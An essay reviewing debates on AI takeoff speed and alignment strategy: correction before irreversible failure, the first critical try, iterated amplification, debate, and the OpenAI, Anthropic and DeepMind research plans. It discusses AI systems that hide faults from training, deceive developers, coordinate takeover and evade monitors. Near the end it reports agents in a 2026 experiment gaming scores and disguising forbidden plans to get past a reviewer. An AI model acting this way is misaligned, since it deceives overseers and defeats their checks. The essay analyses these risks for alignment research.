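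A four-year doubling of world output does not make anyone safer by itself. Someone who wants to get from there to a plan of correcting each system's faults before building the next has to assume several other things:

- Weaker systems fail in the same ways as dangerous ones.
- Developers have time to fix those failures before a system can do irreversible harm.
- Failures that people can see change how companies and governments behave.
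- Many people outside the safety community work on alignment, because their products need it.
- No single project gains a decisive strategic advantage.

A slow takeoff makes each of these more likely and guarantees none of them.

### Choosing what other people will neglect

In April 2022, Buck Shlegeris, an alignment researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, explicitly reasoned from a view of takeoff to a strategy. He had mostly come to expect a slow takeoff, but then noticed he was still picturing his work as if takeoff would be fast.

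If takeoff is fast, he argued, the danger of an AI seizing power will never look much more obvious than it did in 2022, so the people already worried about it will do most of the alignment research. Like researchers in an ordinary field, they want a technical problem solved and try to solve it. If takeoff is slow, many aspects of the problem will appear first in commercial systems that cannot kill everyone, and industry will put a great deal of work into solving those. The worried minority should then predict which parts of the problem industry will miss through too little caution or planning, and work on those parts.

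Shlegeris called this a "weird collaboration across time" with a larger group of researchers who care less about the distant future. Choosing a project becomes partly a sociological question, because it depends on what will be obvious to whom, and when. For example, he expected developers to adopt simple versions of amplification and debate, two well-known alignment proposals, without prompting from safety researchers.

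Some commenters doubted that industry's contribution would divide up so neatly. One thought that, by most reasonable definitions of alignment, people with no particular fear of extinction already did most of the research. The same commenter allowed that Shlegeris might be counting only work that was likely to scale to superintelligence or was motivated by that fear. Counting the rest would weaken Shlegeris's description of the fast-takeoff world but support his advice, since others would already be doing part of the work. Another commenter imagined engineers who train a self-driving car in simulation and find it exploiting flaws in their measure of good driving. They add 1,001 patches, including a slight preference for looking at street signs, until the car behaves reasonably most of the time. An economy full of such systems could approach AGI slowly while industry put enormous effort into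 their behaviour, but none of the patches would help with AGI.

The premise that others will do much of the work in a slow takeoff can also support the opposite advice. If hardly anyone will have prepared for a fast takeoff, one more researcher may contribute most by preparing for that, even if it is less likely. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects this as a reason to mostly neglect slow takeoff. It argues that slow takeoff is safer overall, but that the benefits depend on competent institutions or luck. Shlegeris's argument therefore helps a researcher choose among problems within a slow takeoff, but doesn't settle how much effort should go into preparing for one.

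### Problems that training hides

The most damaging reply to Shlegeris came from a commenter who accepted his account of the years before AGI but denied that those years would make the danger clearer. Developers train their systems to stop producing visible faults. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, people rate a model's outputs, and training makes outputs like the highly rated ones more common. Raters penalise the faults they notice, so a model can score well either by lacking a fault or by concealing it. The commenter expected that the systems that looked most successful at any time would be those whose training had favoured hidden problems over visible ones.

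Shlegeris thought people would notice anyway. He said most machine learning researchers agreed that Facebook's news feed was optimised for clicks in a way users disliked, and that they believed this largely from using it. The commenter replied that this situation was unstable, because users complained and Facebook moved to a measure less centred on clicks. An echo chamber lasts longer because each user likes what they see, but people can still recognise the harm to others and put pressure on the company. The faults that survive every round of correction are the ones nobody notices or nobody traces to the algorithm. Corrections can even add to these faults. If a company fights misinformation by promoting an official view that is wrong, few people will catch the error, because most authoritative sources will share it.

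This example can't show how common hidden faults are, since any fault we can point to has already been found. But it does explain why a fall in reported problems is weak evidence of alignment. *Nicholas Decker in Hell*, a parable on Astral Codex Ten, makes a similar point about punishment. A scholar beats a captive for saying what he would do to his captors, then declares that the captive has learned not to want it. The *Appendices* to an essay on the easiest path to transformative AI say that training ever more powerful agents on varied tasks with human feedback and automated rewards would likely lead to takeover eventually, even if developers test for unintended behaviour and train it away. They add that people might avoid this if they become worried enough to switch to a strategy designed to prevent it.

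Christiano accepted part of this in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his 2022 response to Yudkowsky's list of reasons for expecting catastrophe. He agreed that, above some level of ability, AIs with a wide range of motives would behave well in training to preserve their influence. But he thought researchers could study this deception in advance. In his view, everyone dies if they fail to solve it, but if they succeed, they can study whatever other problems it was hiding. He also doubted that AIs would conceal their abilities, because developers constantly train for impressive results and so select against systems that hold back. That is a good reason to expect advance notice of what AIs can do, but a weaker reason to expect notice of what they want, because a system can do impressive work while hiding its motives.

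### How many corrections fit into a takeoff

Even a visible failure helps only if developers have time to correct it, and that depends on takeoff. Each round of correction requires diagnosing the failure, changing the method and testing the result. The number of rounds developers can complete is the time from the failure's first appearance to the first occasion on which it would be irreversible, divided by the time one round takes and rounded down.

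| From first appearance to first irreversible occurrence | Time for one fix | Complete rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 6 months | 8 |
| 1 year | 6 months | 2 |
| 1 year | 1.5 months | 8 |
| 3 months | 6 months | 0 |
| No interval: the failure appears only above the danger threshold | Any | 0 |

The simplest argument that a slower takeoff is safer is that it leaves more time between when a failure appears and when it becomes irreversible. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* forecasts a transition of roughly three years. If each fix took six months, that would allow six rounds of fixes, provided the failure appeared at the very beginning and did not become irreversible until the end.

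If each fix takes a quarter as long, the same number of rounds can fit into a quarter of the time. Christiano expected something similar, writing in 2022 that by the time AI doubles the pace of AI research, it should also be able to greatly accelerate alignment research. He thought this refuted the argument that self-improvement would quickly make AI capable enough to be lethal while alignment research stood still, though he agreed with Yudkowsky that it did not eliminate the problem.

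Some of the work needed for a solution may not speed up, however. Another commenter on Shlegeris's post pointed out that if takeoff lasts *N* years and the necessary research takes *N* + 1, the outcome is bad even when *N* is large. Extra researchers cannot always make up for this, because some work has to be done in sequence. Every organisation with a supercomputer must also understand the solution and apply it, and even ideas as well supported as evolution and plate tectonics took decades to be widely accepted. The commenter wanted research on the basic technical problem to start immediately, even if slow takeoff were certain. For example, a proof that no safe AGI can come from current methods would be far more useful now than five years later. Researchers who wanted to steer the field towards a safer kind of AI would likewise need to know well in advance which kind that was.

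This limits Shlegeris's advice but doesn't contradict it. Industry is likely to neglect work that takes many years and that no company needs for its next product.

The speed of takeoff makes no difference to the failure in the last row. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that acts harmfully only once it is sure it can hide everything. Developers could spend twenty years just below that threshold without seeing the behaviour they needed to correct. They might still find its cause by other means, such as examining the system's internal workings, but not by waiting for the system to misbehave.

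### Whether warnings change what people do

Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, used the first months of the covid pandemic to test the hope that institutions respond to warnings. In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), she listed three things a slow takeoff is supposed to let people do: learn from experience, act on warning signs, and agree in time that there is a serious problem. She thought the pandemic had offered the same opportunities and that most of the world's institutions had wasted them.

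Governments had experience with SARS, but its lessons did not carry over to a virus that people without symptoms could spread. Western countries had at least a month's warning while covid was spreading in China, but most did not use it to stock up on protective equipment or build testing capacity. People were still dismissing the disease as "just like the flu" in March 2020. Krakovna concluded that without more competent institutions, it was not clear that slow takeoff would be much safer than fast.

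Some readers replied that the pandemic was more like a fast takeoff, so it would be weak evidence of how institutions would cope with several years of increasingly disruptive AI. This objection is reasonable when applied to the month of warning, but less so when applied to the decades in which experts warned of a pandemic and governments did not stockpile supplies. Krakovna was later somewhat encouraged by the reaction to the Omicron variant, which was generally quicker than the reaction to the original virus. Institutions may improve with practice, at least when a new warning resembles earlier ones.

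Familiarity could also reduce caution. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* describes two ways in which AI might become normal. People might come to treat it like nuclear power, which everyone knows requires elaborate safety measures, perhaps after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. The essay considers it more plausible that the remaining worries would sound more alarmist with each new system that causes no catastrophe. A society that depended on AI would also be reluctant to give it up.

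The essay's historical examples suggest that an abrupt danger can be easier to confront. Before the first nuclear test and before CERN's experiments, people feared a global catastrophe, and scientists examined the risk because there was an identifiable moment after which it would be too late. When danger grows in small steps, researchers may take each step without reassessing the risk. Small risks can also add up. Twenty steps, each with an independent 1% chance of catastrophe, carry a combined risk of about 18%. According to the essay, engineers who move in small steps should still catch more dangers than those who make one leap.

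Belief in a gradual takeoff could become a reason to ignore a warning. In one hypothetical from the takeoff debate, a company called OpenSoft builds a system far better than GPT-3 that still makes silly mistakes. MIRI warns that the system may already be deceiving its developers and may be able to take over the world if released. OpenSoft replies that discontinuities are unlikely and that AI has not yet made the enormous profits that should come first.

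Christiano was more optimistic than Yudkowsky mainly because of what he thought researchers could learn. He did not rely on institutions responding well. In 2022 he wrote that there would probably be no strong consensus about catastrophic risk until AI posed a meaningful threat to human survival each year. In 2019 he had thought humanity had about an even chance of rising to such a challenge, but covid lowered his confidence.

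### The first critical try

A slow takeoff should make it harder for one project to dominate, because its rivals will have systems nearly as good. But Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a gradual takeoff could still lead to a decisive strategic advantage. Having many competitors also has drawbacks. One reader of Christiano's essay observed that in a fast takeoff, the first aligned AI would only have to prevent anyone from building a misaligned one, and its strongest opponents would be human. In a slow takeoff, aligned systems might have to compete with misaligned superintelligences already in use, while also bearing any disadvantages that come from being made safe. Christiano agreed that neither case was strictly easier.

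Yudkowsky's best-known argument against relying on correction concerns the first critical try, the first time an AI could cause irreversible catastrophe if its alignment had failed. He did not deny that people could learn from weaker systems beforehand, but argued that once an AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, a mistake leaves nobody to learn from it. He thought that if humanity could go back four years after every catastrophe and try again, it would work out within a hundred years which ideas were sound. *Do we have a plan for the "first critical try" problem* pairs this argument with his claim that alignment developed under safe conditions must carry over to very different, dangerous ones.

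In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, separated the parts of this argument that are true by definition from the parts that need evidence. It is true by definition that anyone who wants a failure never to happen must avoid it on the first try and on every later one. Sipping from a new bottle of water is a critical try in this sense, because the water could contain a deadly poison, but nobody worries because poison is so unlikely. People also sometimes succeed at difficult things the first time. Before they landed on the Moon, they had worked on lower-stakes problems similar enough to the real one to be confident of success. Carlsmith thought people worry that no lower-stakes case will be similar enough for AI, for instance because AIs actively work against attempts to learn their motives.

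He placed the critical try at the point where AIs first gain a decisive strategic advantage over humanity, meaning they could kill or disempower everyone if they tried. From then on, survival depends on what the AIs choose to do, because they are no longer too weak to succeed. He distinguished four ways of reaching that point.

| Kind of advantage | What would be enough for takeover | Carlsmith's view of how avoidable it is |
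|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI tries, without help from other AIs | Avoidable if the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to each AI |
| Coordination | A group of AIs that can coordinate chooses to take over together | Harder to avoid, because people will probably need some AIs to restrain others |
| Short-term correlation | Many AIs seek power within a short period, even without coordinating | Harder still, because preventing communication between AIs does not remove it |
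| Long-term correlation | Many AIs seek power over a long period, even without coordinating | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have longer to notice and correct each case |

A gradual takeoff with many competing projects helps most against takeover by a single AI. It may do little against a coordinated takeover, since the AIs that keep any one system from taking over could be powerful enough to take over together. However, AIs that can constrain one another may still be unable to conspire. Carlsmith suggested preventing them from communicating unmonitored, though he doubted this would work on highly superintelligent systems. Even AIs that never communicate could act at the same time if a war or natural disaster gave them all a better chance of success, or if one visible attempt encouraged the rest. So the critical try remains even if no project gains a decisive strategic advantage.

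The critical try does not require a jump in ability either. Carlsmith noted that each new AI might be only somewhat more likely than the last to succeed at a takeover. Developers might then not know when they had made their first critical try, and would face others after it. He also allowed that a critical try might be safe however developers went about it, if AIs trained in the usual way happen not to want power. But developers who could not tell whether this was true would still be taking a frightening gamble.

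Christiano accepted that alignment has to work on the first critical try. He accused Yudkowsky of moving from this to the much stronger claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before that try. Researchers already had small models of alignment failures, standards for understanding a network's internal workings that they could not yet meet, and theoretical questions they could not answer. He also expected developers to keep training systems as their intelligence gradually rose, so alignment would not have to survive one drastic change from weak to strong. But he thought that having to succeed on the first critical try made the institutional problem vastly harder, because companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, and nothing forces them to solve it in time.

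Experiments may not settle the disagreement before then. In a comment on his dispute with Christiano about learning systems, Yudkowsky (2016) imagined simple systems showing some pathology. Christiano might say that greater predictive power would fix it, and Yudkowsky would reply that even if it would, the world might end first. They would draw different conclusions about the dangerous system from the same failure in a weak one.

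### Choosing between plans

Choosing a strategy requires estimating how well each plan would work under slow and fast takeoff, as well as how likely a slow takeoff is. Suppose plan A relies on learning from weaker systems. With invented numbers, say it has a 50% chance of working if takeoff is slow and no chance if takeoff is fast, while plan B has a 10% chance either way. If *p* is the probability of slow takeoff, plan A succeeds with probability 0.5 × *p*, so it is the better choice whenever *p* is above 20%.

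Now suppose alignment is harder than that, so that plan A works only 5% of the time even in a slow takeoff.

| Probability of slow takeoff | Plan A, if it works 50% of the time in a slow takeoff | Plan A, if it works 5% of the time in a slow takeoff | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.5% | 10% |
| 20% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| 50% | 25% | 2.5% | 10% |
| 90% | 45% | 4.5% | 10% |
| 100% | 50% | 5% | 10% |

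With the lower figure, plan B is better however likely slow takeoff is. If two people think plan A works 50% of the time in a slow takeoff, both should choose it, even if one puts the probability of slow takeoff at 30% and the other at 90%. But if they agree on 90%, and one thinks plan A works 50% of the time in a slow takeoff while the other thinks 5%, they should choose different plans. Harder alignment might also make plan B less likely to work, but it need not if plan B is not to build the dangerous system.

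Beliefs about the difficulty of alignment can therefore outweigh beliefs about takeoff, and may also determine whether the critical try is much of an obstacle. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* takes its title from a comparison by Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. It considers what happens if alignment turns out to be easy for the systems people can test. If the methods also work on superintelligence, humanity is probably all right, but if they don't, there is a large risk that everyone dies. The essay considers it more likely that alignment is hard. A commenter took Olah's easy case to mean that something like current training and testing would work all the way to superintelligence. Making a superintelligence accept correction might then be fairly simple, and takeoff might be slow enough for developers to test their methods on weaker systems first. The first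 critical try would hardly matter in that case, but only if alignment is easy and takeoff is slow.

The table also treats slow takeoff as one situation, although it could involve honest or deceptive AIs, cautious or reckless companies, and few or many competitors. Christiano had warned in 2018 against choosing plans from such simplified cases. He thought it reasonable to hope that a plan that works in several of them would also work in the messier real world, but that separate plans for each case were more likely to fit that case's assumptions too closely.

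## Aligning AI built with existing methods

A plan to learn from weaker systems assumes that developers will build the dangerous ones in much the same way. In November 2016, fifteen months before his essay on takeoff, Christiano argued that alignment researchers should concentrate on "prosaic" AGI, which developers could build without any fundamentally new ideas about the nature of intelligence. Work on aligning such systems is called prosaic alignment. Christiano claimed only that prosaic AGI had more than a 10% chance of arriving, but he thought any other AGI would probably use many of the same techniques. He also argued that prosaic AGI was more likely if AGI came soon, when people would have the least time to prepare.

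His main worry was reinforcement learning, which trains a system to get a high score on some measure. He imagined a company run by an AI trained to maximise profit. It might sell cheaper widgets than its human rivals, but also influence government policy and extort people. The law could restrain such companies while they were weak. If they became much more powerful than their shareholders, the shareholders would have no ready way to make them serve human interests instead of profit.

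Christiano thought researchers should start working on the problem before such systems existed. Having one to study might make them several times more efficient, but it would not give them a basic approach if they had none. He also argued that the gain from waiting was limited. Suppose the right solution depends entirely on one unknown detail of the design, and the most likely version of that detail has a 25% chance of being correct. Researchers who wait to find out will be at most four times as efficient as those who assume that version now.

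Prosaic alignment therefore assumes that advanced AI will be built with existing methods, which could be true even if takeoff is fast. For example, Yudkowsky's weak universal system, which becomes dangerous when someone gives it a hundred times more computing power, could be built entirely with existing methods. The speed of takeoff matters more for the techniques that Christiano and his colleagues later developed, because those use each model to help supervise the next.

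Other researchers were starting from existing methods at about the same time. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which Christiano co-wrote, listed five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning systems, such as a system finding an unintended way to get a high score. MIRI also began a project on aligning AI built with existing methods, and its 2016 talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* called it plausible that AGI would have much in common with present-day machine learning. But in the project's agenda, Taylor et al. (2016) insisted that solutions also apply to far more capable systems. They considered a method unsatisfactory in the long term if it depended on the system not knowing some discoverable fact or not thinking of some strategy.

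Several people at MIRI doubted that anyone could align prosaic AGI without understanding intelligence much more deeply. Christiano replied that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution. If prosaic AGI could not be aligned, he wanted to know early, because people would then have to coordinate to avoid building it.

### Supervising a model that knows more than its supervisors

The simplest of the techniques is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of outputs, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which output people will prefer. In the usual version, if the reward model gives two outputs the scores *a* and *b*, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^(*b* − *a*)), so a lead of two points implies a probability of about 88%. Developers then train the main model to produce outputs with high scores.

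OpenAI trained GPT-3 further with human feedback and called the result InstructGPT. Christiano had earlier run the company's language model alignment team (Filan, 2021). OpenAI presented the work as significant progress on alignment, Kahn reported in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”* (2022). People preferred InstructGPT to a model 100 times larger without this training. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), the training took about 20,000 hours of human feedback and less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

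According to the same document, the method has a "fundamental limitation" because it assumes people can accurately judge what the model does. They can usually tell whether a short answer is helpful, but not whether a scientific paper or a large codebase is free of errors. If the next model is far more capable than its raters, training rewards it for whatever convinces them, and it may learn to tell them what they want to hear. Collecting more ratings does not fix this if the raters keep making the same mistake.

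Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed making the supervisors more capable as the models improve. Their method, iterated amplification, repeats four steps:

1. A person takes a question that is too hard to answer alone and splits it into easier ones.
2. Copies of the current model answer the easier questions, and the person combines their answers.
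3. Developers train a new model to produce the combined answer directly, a step known as distillation.
4. The new model replaces the old one, and the person moves on to harder questions.

If the person asks ten subquestions each time, the first new model imitates an answer built from ten of the original model's answers, the second imitates one built from a hundred, and the third imitates one built from a thousand. OpenAI used the same idea to train a model that summarises books. Someone who does not know a book takes a long time to judge a summary of it, so the model helped by summarising the chapters.

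In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), Christiano compared his method to AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor. The program searched through possible continuations to find better moves than its network would have chosen alone. The network was then trained to choose those moves without the search, which corresponds to the distillation step in Christiano's method. A commenter thought making distillation safe was the hardest part of the proposal. A network can learn to match its teacher's answers in training without learning the teacher's reasons for them.

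Amplification works only if progress is continuous, with each increase in ability small compared with what the supervisors gain from using the current model. A person with many copies of that model should be able to check a successor that is only as capable as the team. If the successor is far more capable, the team may not understand it and would then have the same problem as an unaided rater.

The process might also stall. Christiano's *Capability amplification* prompted a discussion of "obstructions", abilities that repeated amplification cannot always raise to their maximum. If an important ability is an obstruction, developers have to either stop there or train for it another way. That other training could produce a model that its supervisors cannot check.

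Yudkowsky doubted that the scheme could work at all. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, he complained that Christiano's answers to individual objections seemed to make other difficulties worse, and that he saw no concrete design in which everything worked at once. He also asked how a large number of small, not very bright agents could together reach a powerful understanding, and suspected that they would in effect be running an AGI whose workings none of them understood. In replies included in MIRI's copy of the exchange, Christiano answered that misalignment comes from specific pressures in training and does not appear by magic. He wanted to build weak agents free of those pressures, combine them without introducing new ones, and repeat. Yudkowsky's objection is strongest against distillation, because each round of training could introduce such a pressure.

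In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, then at OpenAI, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a different way to help the supervisor. Two copies of a model argue for different answers to a question, and a person decides which made the better case. Developers reward the winner. The three hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie, so that the best strategy would be to tell the truth.

Suppose a claim rests on ten others, each of those on ten more, and so on for four levels. Checking everything would mean examining 10,000 basic claims. In a debate, the opponent picks the claim it considers false at each level, so after four choices the judge has to check only one basic claim.

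Judging a debate takes less work than checking the whole argument, but the judge must still be able to recognise an error when someone points to it. If the next model is far more capable, its mistakes may lie in individual steps that nobody can check, or the side arguing for the false answer may be more persuasive. Two copies of a misaligned model might also share an interest in misleading the judge.

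OpenAI had some early evidence that criticism from a model helps people find flaws. It trained a model to write critical comments on its own summaries, and people who read the comments found 50% more flaws on average. The comments also helped with summaries that humans had deliberately written to be plausible but wrong. But people can check a summary against its source, so it is much easier to judge than an argument in a field where the judge knows less than the debaters.

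By April 2022, Shlegeris, who had helped write the 2018 paper on amplification, had come to see iterated distillation and amplification as "futurism, not a proposal", though he called this slogan slightly exaggerated. He thought Christiano and Irving had worked out the natural limits of what developers would do anyway, but he was not sure developers would take the techniques to those limits.

### The labs' research plans

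OpenAI's August 2022 plan followed this line of thought closely. Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu wrote that no known solution to alignment would keep working however capable AI became, and that finding one was probably very difficult. They aimed instead to build a system that could do alignment research faster and better than people, and to align it well enough to trust its work. It would then help align later systems.

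They gave two reasons for thinking this would be easier. Such a system would need human-level ability only in the relevant subjects, and judging alignment research should be much easier than producing it. They also assumed that the transition from existing systems to AGI would be "somewhat continuous", and warned that if there were a major discontinuity, most of what they had learned from models like InstructGPT might not be directly useful.

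The plan requires a period when models can advance alignment research but would not yet be dangerous if poorly aligned. OpenAI acknowledged that this period might never come, because the least capable model that could help might already be too dangerous. A slow takeoff makes the period more likely, and longer if it occurs, but does not guarantee that models will become useful for alignment research before they become dangerous.

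Even a safe assistant could speed up research that makes AI more capable rather than alignment research. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* quotes a March 2022 essay in which Leike admitted that much of the daily work in alignment resembles other machine learning research. By the time AI contributed significantly to alignment, it might already be automating capabilities research. Another critic estimated that OpenAI then employed about 100 people to improve its models' capabilities and 30 on alignment, and expected it to divide its AI assistants' time similarly. The research plan did not commit the company to do otherwise.

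Eleven months later, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) said more bluntly that current techniques "will not scale to superintelligence", because people would not be able to supervise AI much smarter than themselves. The company formed a team under Leike and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and promised the team, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. The team was to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then run it on vast amounts of computing power to align superintelligence step by step. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders resigned.

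Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) begins from the possibility that AI could have an impact comparable to the industrial revolution, perhaps within a decade. The company planned for different levels of difficulty in aligning AI. In the optimistic case, as quoted in the prediction market question *How difficult will Anthropic say the AI alignment problem is?*, existing techniques such as human feedback are "already largely sufficient for alignment". In the intermediate case alignment is possible but takes a great deal of work, and in the pessimistic case nobody can do it. Anthropic did not say how likely it considered each case, but hoped its research would show which was true.

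Planning this way, rather than by choosing a takeoff speed, is sensible if difficulty matters as much as the comparison of plans A and B suggested. It still depends on takeoff in one respect, because if the pessimistic case is true, the evidence for it has to appear in models that cannot yet do irreversible harm. Anthropic held that some safety problems appear only in models near human level, and gave this as a reason to build very capable models itself. In *The Checklist*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic expects AI to begin transforming research gradually, but warns that this phase "may end abruptly" if AI-assisted research speeds itself up enough.

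### DeepMind's continuity assumption

Google DeepMind stated its assumption about takeoff more exactly than either of the other labs. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) rely on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general AI ability will improve fairly smoothly as computing power, research effort and data increase. They think that if a small increase in these inputs turned a chatbot into a system that could replace all human workers, developers would very probably fail to foresee some major problem. They deliberately assume nothing about how much calendar time each improvement takes.

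Suppose, for example, that an improvement requires ten times more input. Developers have been multiplying the computing power used in the largest training runs by about four each year, so a tenfold increase takes about twenty months. If automated researchers supplied the same increase in two months, DeepMind's assumption would still hold, but people would have a tenth of the time to respond.

Shah and colleagues consider such an acceleration plausible. They use a simple model of what happens if AI does all the research on its own software while the amount of hardware stays fixed. Let *A* be the efficiency of the software. In the model, *A* grows at a rate proportional to *A* raised to the power 1 + λ − β, where λ measures how much additional research effort speeds progress and β measures how quickly further improvements become harder to find. What matters is the ratio *r* = λ/β:

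- If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, *r* is 2, and each doubling of efficiency takes about 71% as long as the previous one. Progress keeps accelerating.
- If λ is 1 and β is 1.2, *r* is 0.83, and each doubling takes about 15% longer than the previous one. Progress slows.

The cited estimate for computer chess, the best-measured case, is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the data do not clearly rule out a value above 1. In several other fields the median estimate was above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. The model also omits the experiments researchers need to run, which makes it overestimate acceleration, and growth in hardware, which has the opposite effect.

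DeepMind's answer to having little time is to automate safety research as well as AI development. If AI does most of the work in both, progress that is sudden in calendar time will be more gradual relative to the safety work done to prepare for it. Christiano similarly hopes that corrections will speed up as AI progress does. Both hopes apply only to work that AI can do, and some decisions may still have to wait for people.

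The assumption allows a model to improve suddenly at a task, provided that it does not go from complete failure to reliable success in one step, that such jumps are rare enough to handle individually, and that each is confined to a narrow ability. Most of the catastrophes that concern DeepMind require an AI to carry out a complicated plan reliably, so an AI that suddenly became good at one part of the plan would probably still fail at another.

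As evidence, Shah and colleagues cite Christiano's 2018 essay, Grace's finding that large jumps are rare in technology generally, and studies of language models. In one of these studies, researchers forecast average performance on a broad set of tasks across a tenfold increase in computing power and were off by at most 20 percentage points. Individual tasks were less predictable, but the DeepMind team found very few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% correct. GPT-3 did so on a set of mathematical word problems, using over ten times the training computation of the smaller model it was compared with.

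Some apparent jumps come from how researchers score models. A model that gets nine of ten steps right scores zero if the test counts only complete answers. When researchers give partial credit, the same model often seems to improve smoothly. But the DeepMind team concedes that this may be hindsight, because people tend to look for a smooth measure only after seeing a jump on the natural one, which is usually what matters in practice.

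They also respond to Yudkowsky, agreeing that AI improving AI could greatly accelerate progress over time. But they expect the acceleration to come from a rapid increase in research effort, so ability would still rise with its inputs. This response accepts more of Yudkowsky's view than Christiano's definition of slow takeoff does, because it doesn't require world output to double over four years first. It doesn't address his example of an AI that misbehaves only once it can hide everything, an AI that none of the benchmark studies would reveal.

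### An experiment with automated researchers

By 2026, researchers could test part of the labs' plan directly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked whether AI agents could find ways to train other models out of ten common faults, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Two of the three researchers worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

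Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a method, and trained a small open model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the model on three to five public tests. The agents could see the scores but not the test questions. The rules forbade them to copy behaviour from a stronger model or to use test data.

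Each score measured how much of the gap between the model's original result and a perfect one the training had closed. A model that rose from 60% to 80% on a test had closed half the gap. The program took the geometric mean of the scores, so a method that closed half the gap on two tests and none of it on a third scored zero overall. The program also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

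The highest-ranked method for each of the ten faults also improved the model on another test that the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also usually reduced the fault when the model was tested with Petri, an auditing tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. However, the improvements were far from complete. In two runs on flattery used as comparisons for other experiments, the full system closed 23% and 29% of the gap to a perfect score.

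Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for two and a half years on average. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts. The agents did no better when they started from a human idea. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

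In most of the experiment, the agents were much more capable than the models they were correcting, the reverse of the situation that worries people about superintelligence. In one trial closer to the labs' plan, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. They scored 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability. In about 60 hours and over 50 attempts, Sonnet raised the early Opus model's score to 65% on a Petri audit covering all ten faults. The released version, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%.

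That trial supports the idea that a model can help align a slightly more capable one, but it provides little evidence that a model could do the same for a much more capable one. The early version of Opus had already received some alignment training. Unlike in the main experiment, the audit was not an independent test, because Sonnet was working directly to improve the audit score that the researchers reported. The researchers also did not check whether the improvements would survive long further training on other tasks.

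The agents also tried to cheat. Chen and colleagues reviewed 1,601 attempts and confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a better score through random variation. Others copied the tests' format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the program that reviewed proposals. None of the methods reported as successful came from these attempts. But the reviewer that confirmed the cheating was also Claude Opus 4.8, and the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so a more determined agent could hide a larger share of its cheating.

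Public tests exist only for known faults, and many alignment problems have no such test. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, including Irving, who had proposed debate, describe three ways that giving those problems to AI could go wrong. The AI might sabotage the research. It might honestly fail to find a solution, in which case people would at least know they had none. The researchers worry most that an honest AI might produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other AIs notice. Developers would then build a successor they wrongly believed was aligned. The experiment cannot show how likely this is, because its tests were chosen so that mistakes would be visible.

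### Methods that may stop working

All of these plans face the objection that a method may work on weak systems because they are weak. Human feedback works on a model whose answers people can check, and monitoring works on a model that cannot find a way around the monitor. In a footnote to its 2023 announcement, OpenAI added that models might also stop generalising well from training to use, or learn to detect and undermine their supervision. MIRI's researchers called a sudden breakdown of this kind a "sharp left turn".

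Automated research is vulnerable to the same problem. One critic of OpenAI's plan imagined an AI with an IQ of 100 whose methods could align a system with an IQ of 102 but not one of 200. That AI would be little help if the next system had an IQ of 200. According to *Notes on OpenAI’s alignment plan*, even a superintelligent assistant could not learn from experience whether its ideas worked if nobody could safely test them.

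Christiano replies that a method doesn't have to work for every future system. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, MIRI wanted to guarantee that nobody ever creates an unaligned intelligence, while Christiano wanted to leave the next generation of AIs at least as well placed to solve the alignment problem as humans had been. OpenAI's plan has the same structure. This approach makes the first step much easier, but the second generation can inherit an error that the first missed and is better able to hide it.

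OpenAI also proposed to deliberately train some misaligned models and test whether its techniques caught them. A technique that fails this test is inadequate. Passing is weaker evidence that a technique works, because researchers can only train models to have the kinds of misalignment they have thought of.

In case alignment fails, DeepMind plans a second line of defence that treats a model like an untrusted employee, restricting what it can reach and monitoring what it does. The team warns against using such a monitor to train the model, since the model might learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it. Monitoring kept separate from training would partly answer the objection that training can conceal faults, as long as the monitors can follow what the model is doing. Shah and colleagues limit their approach to systems about as capable as the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide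 range of non-physical tasks. They leave the new risks of superintelligence to future work, assuming there will be time for it after systems at that level arrive.

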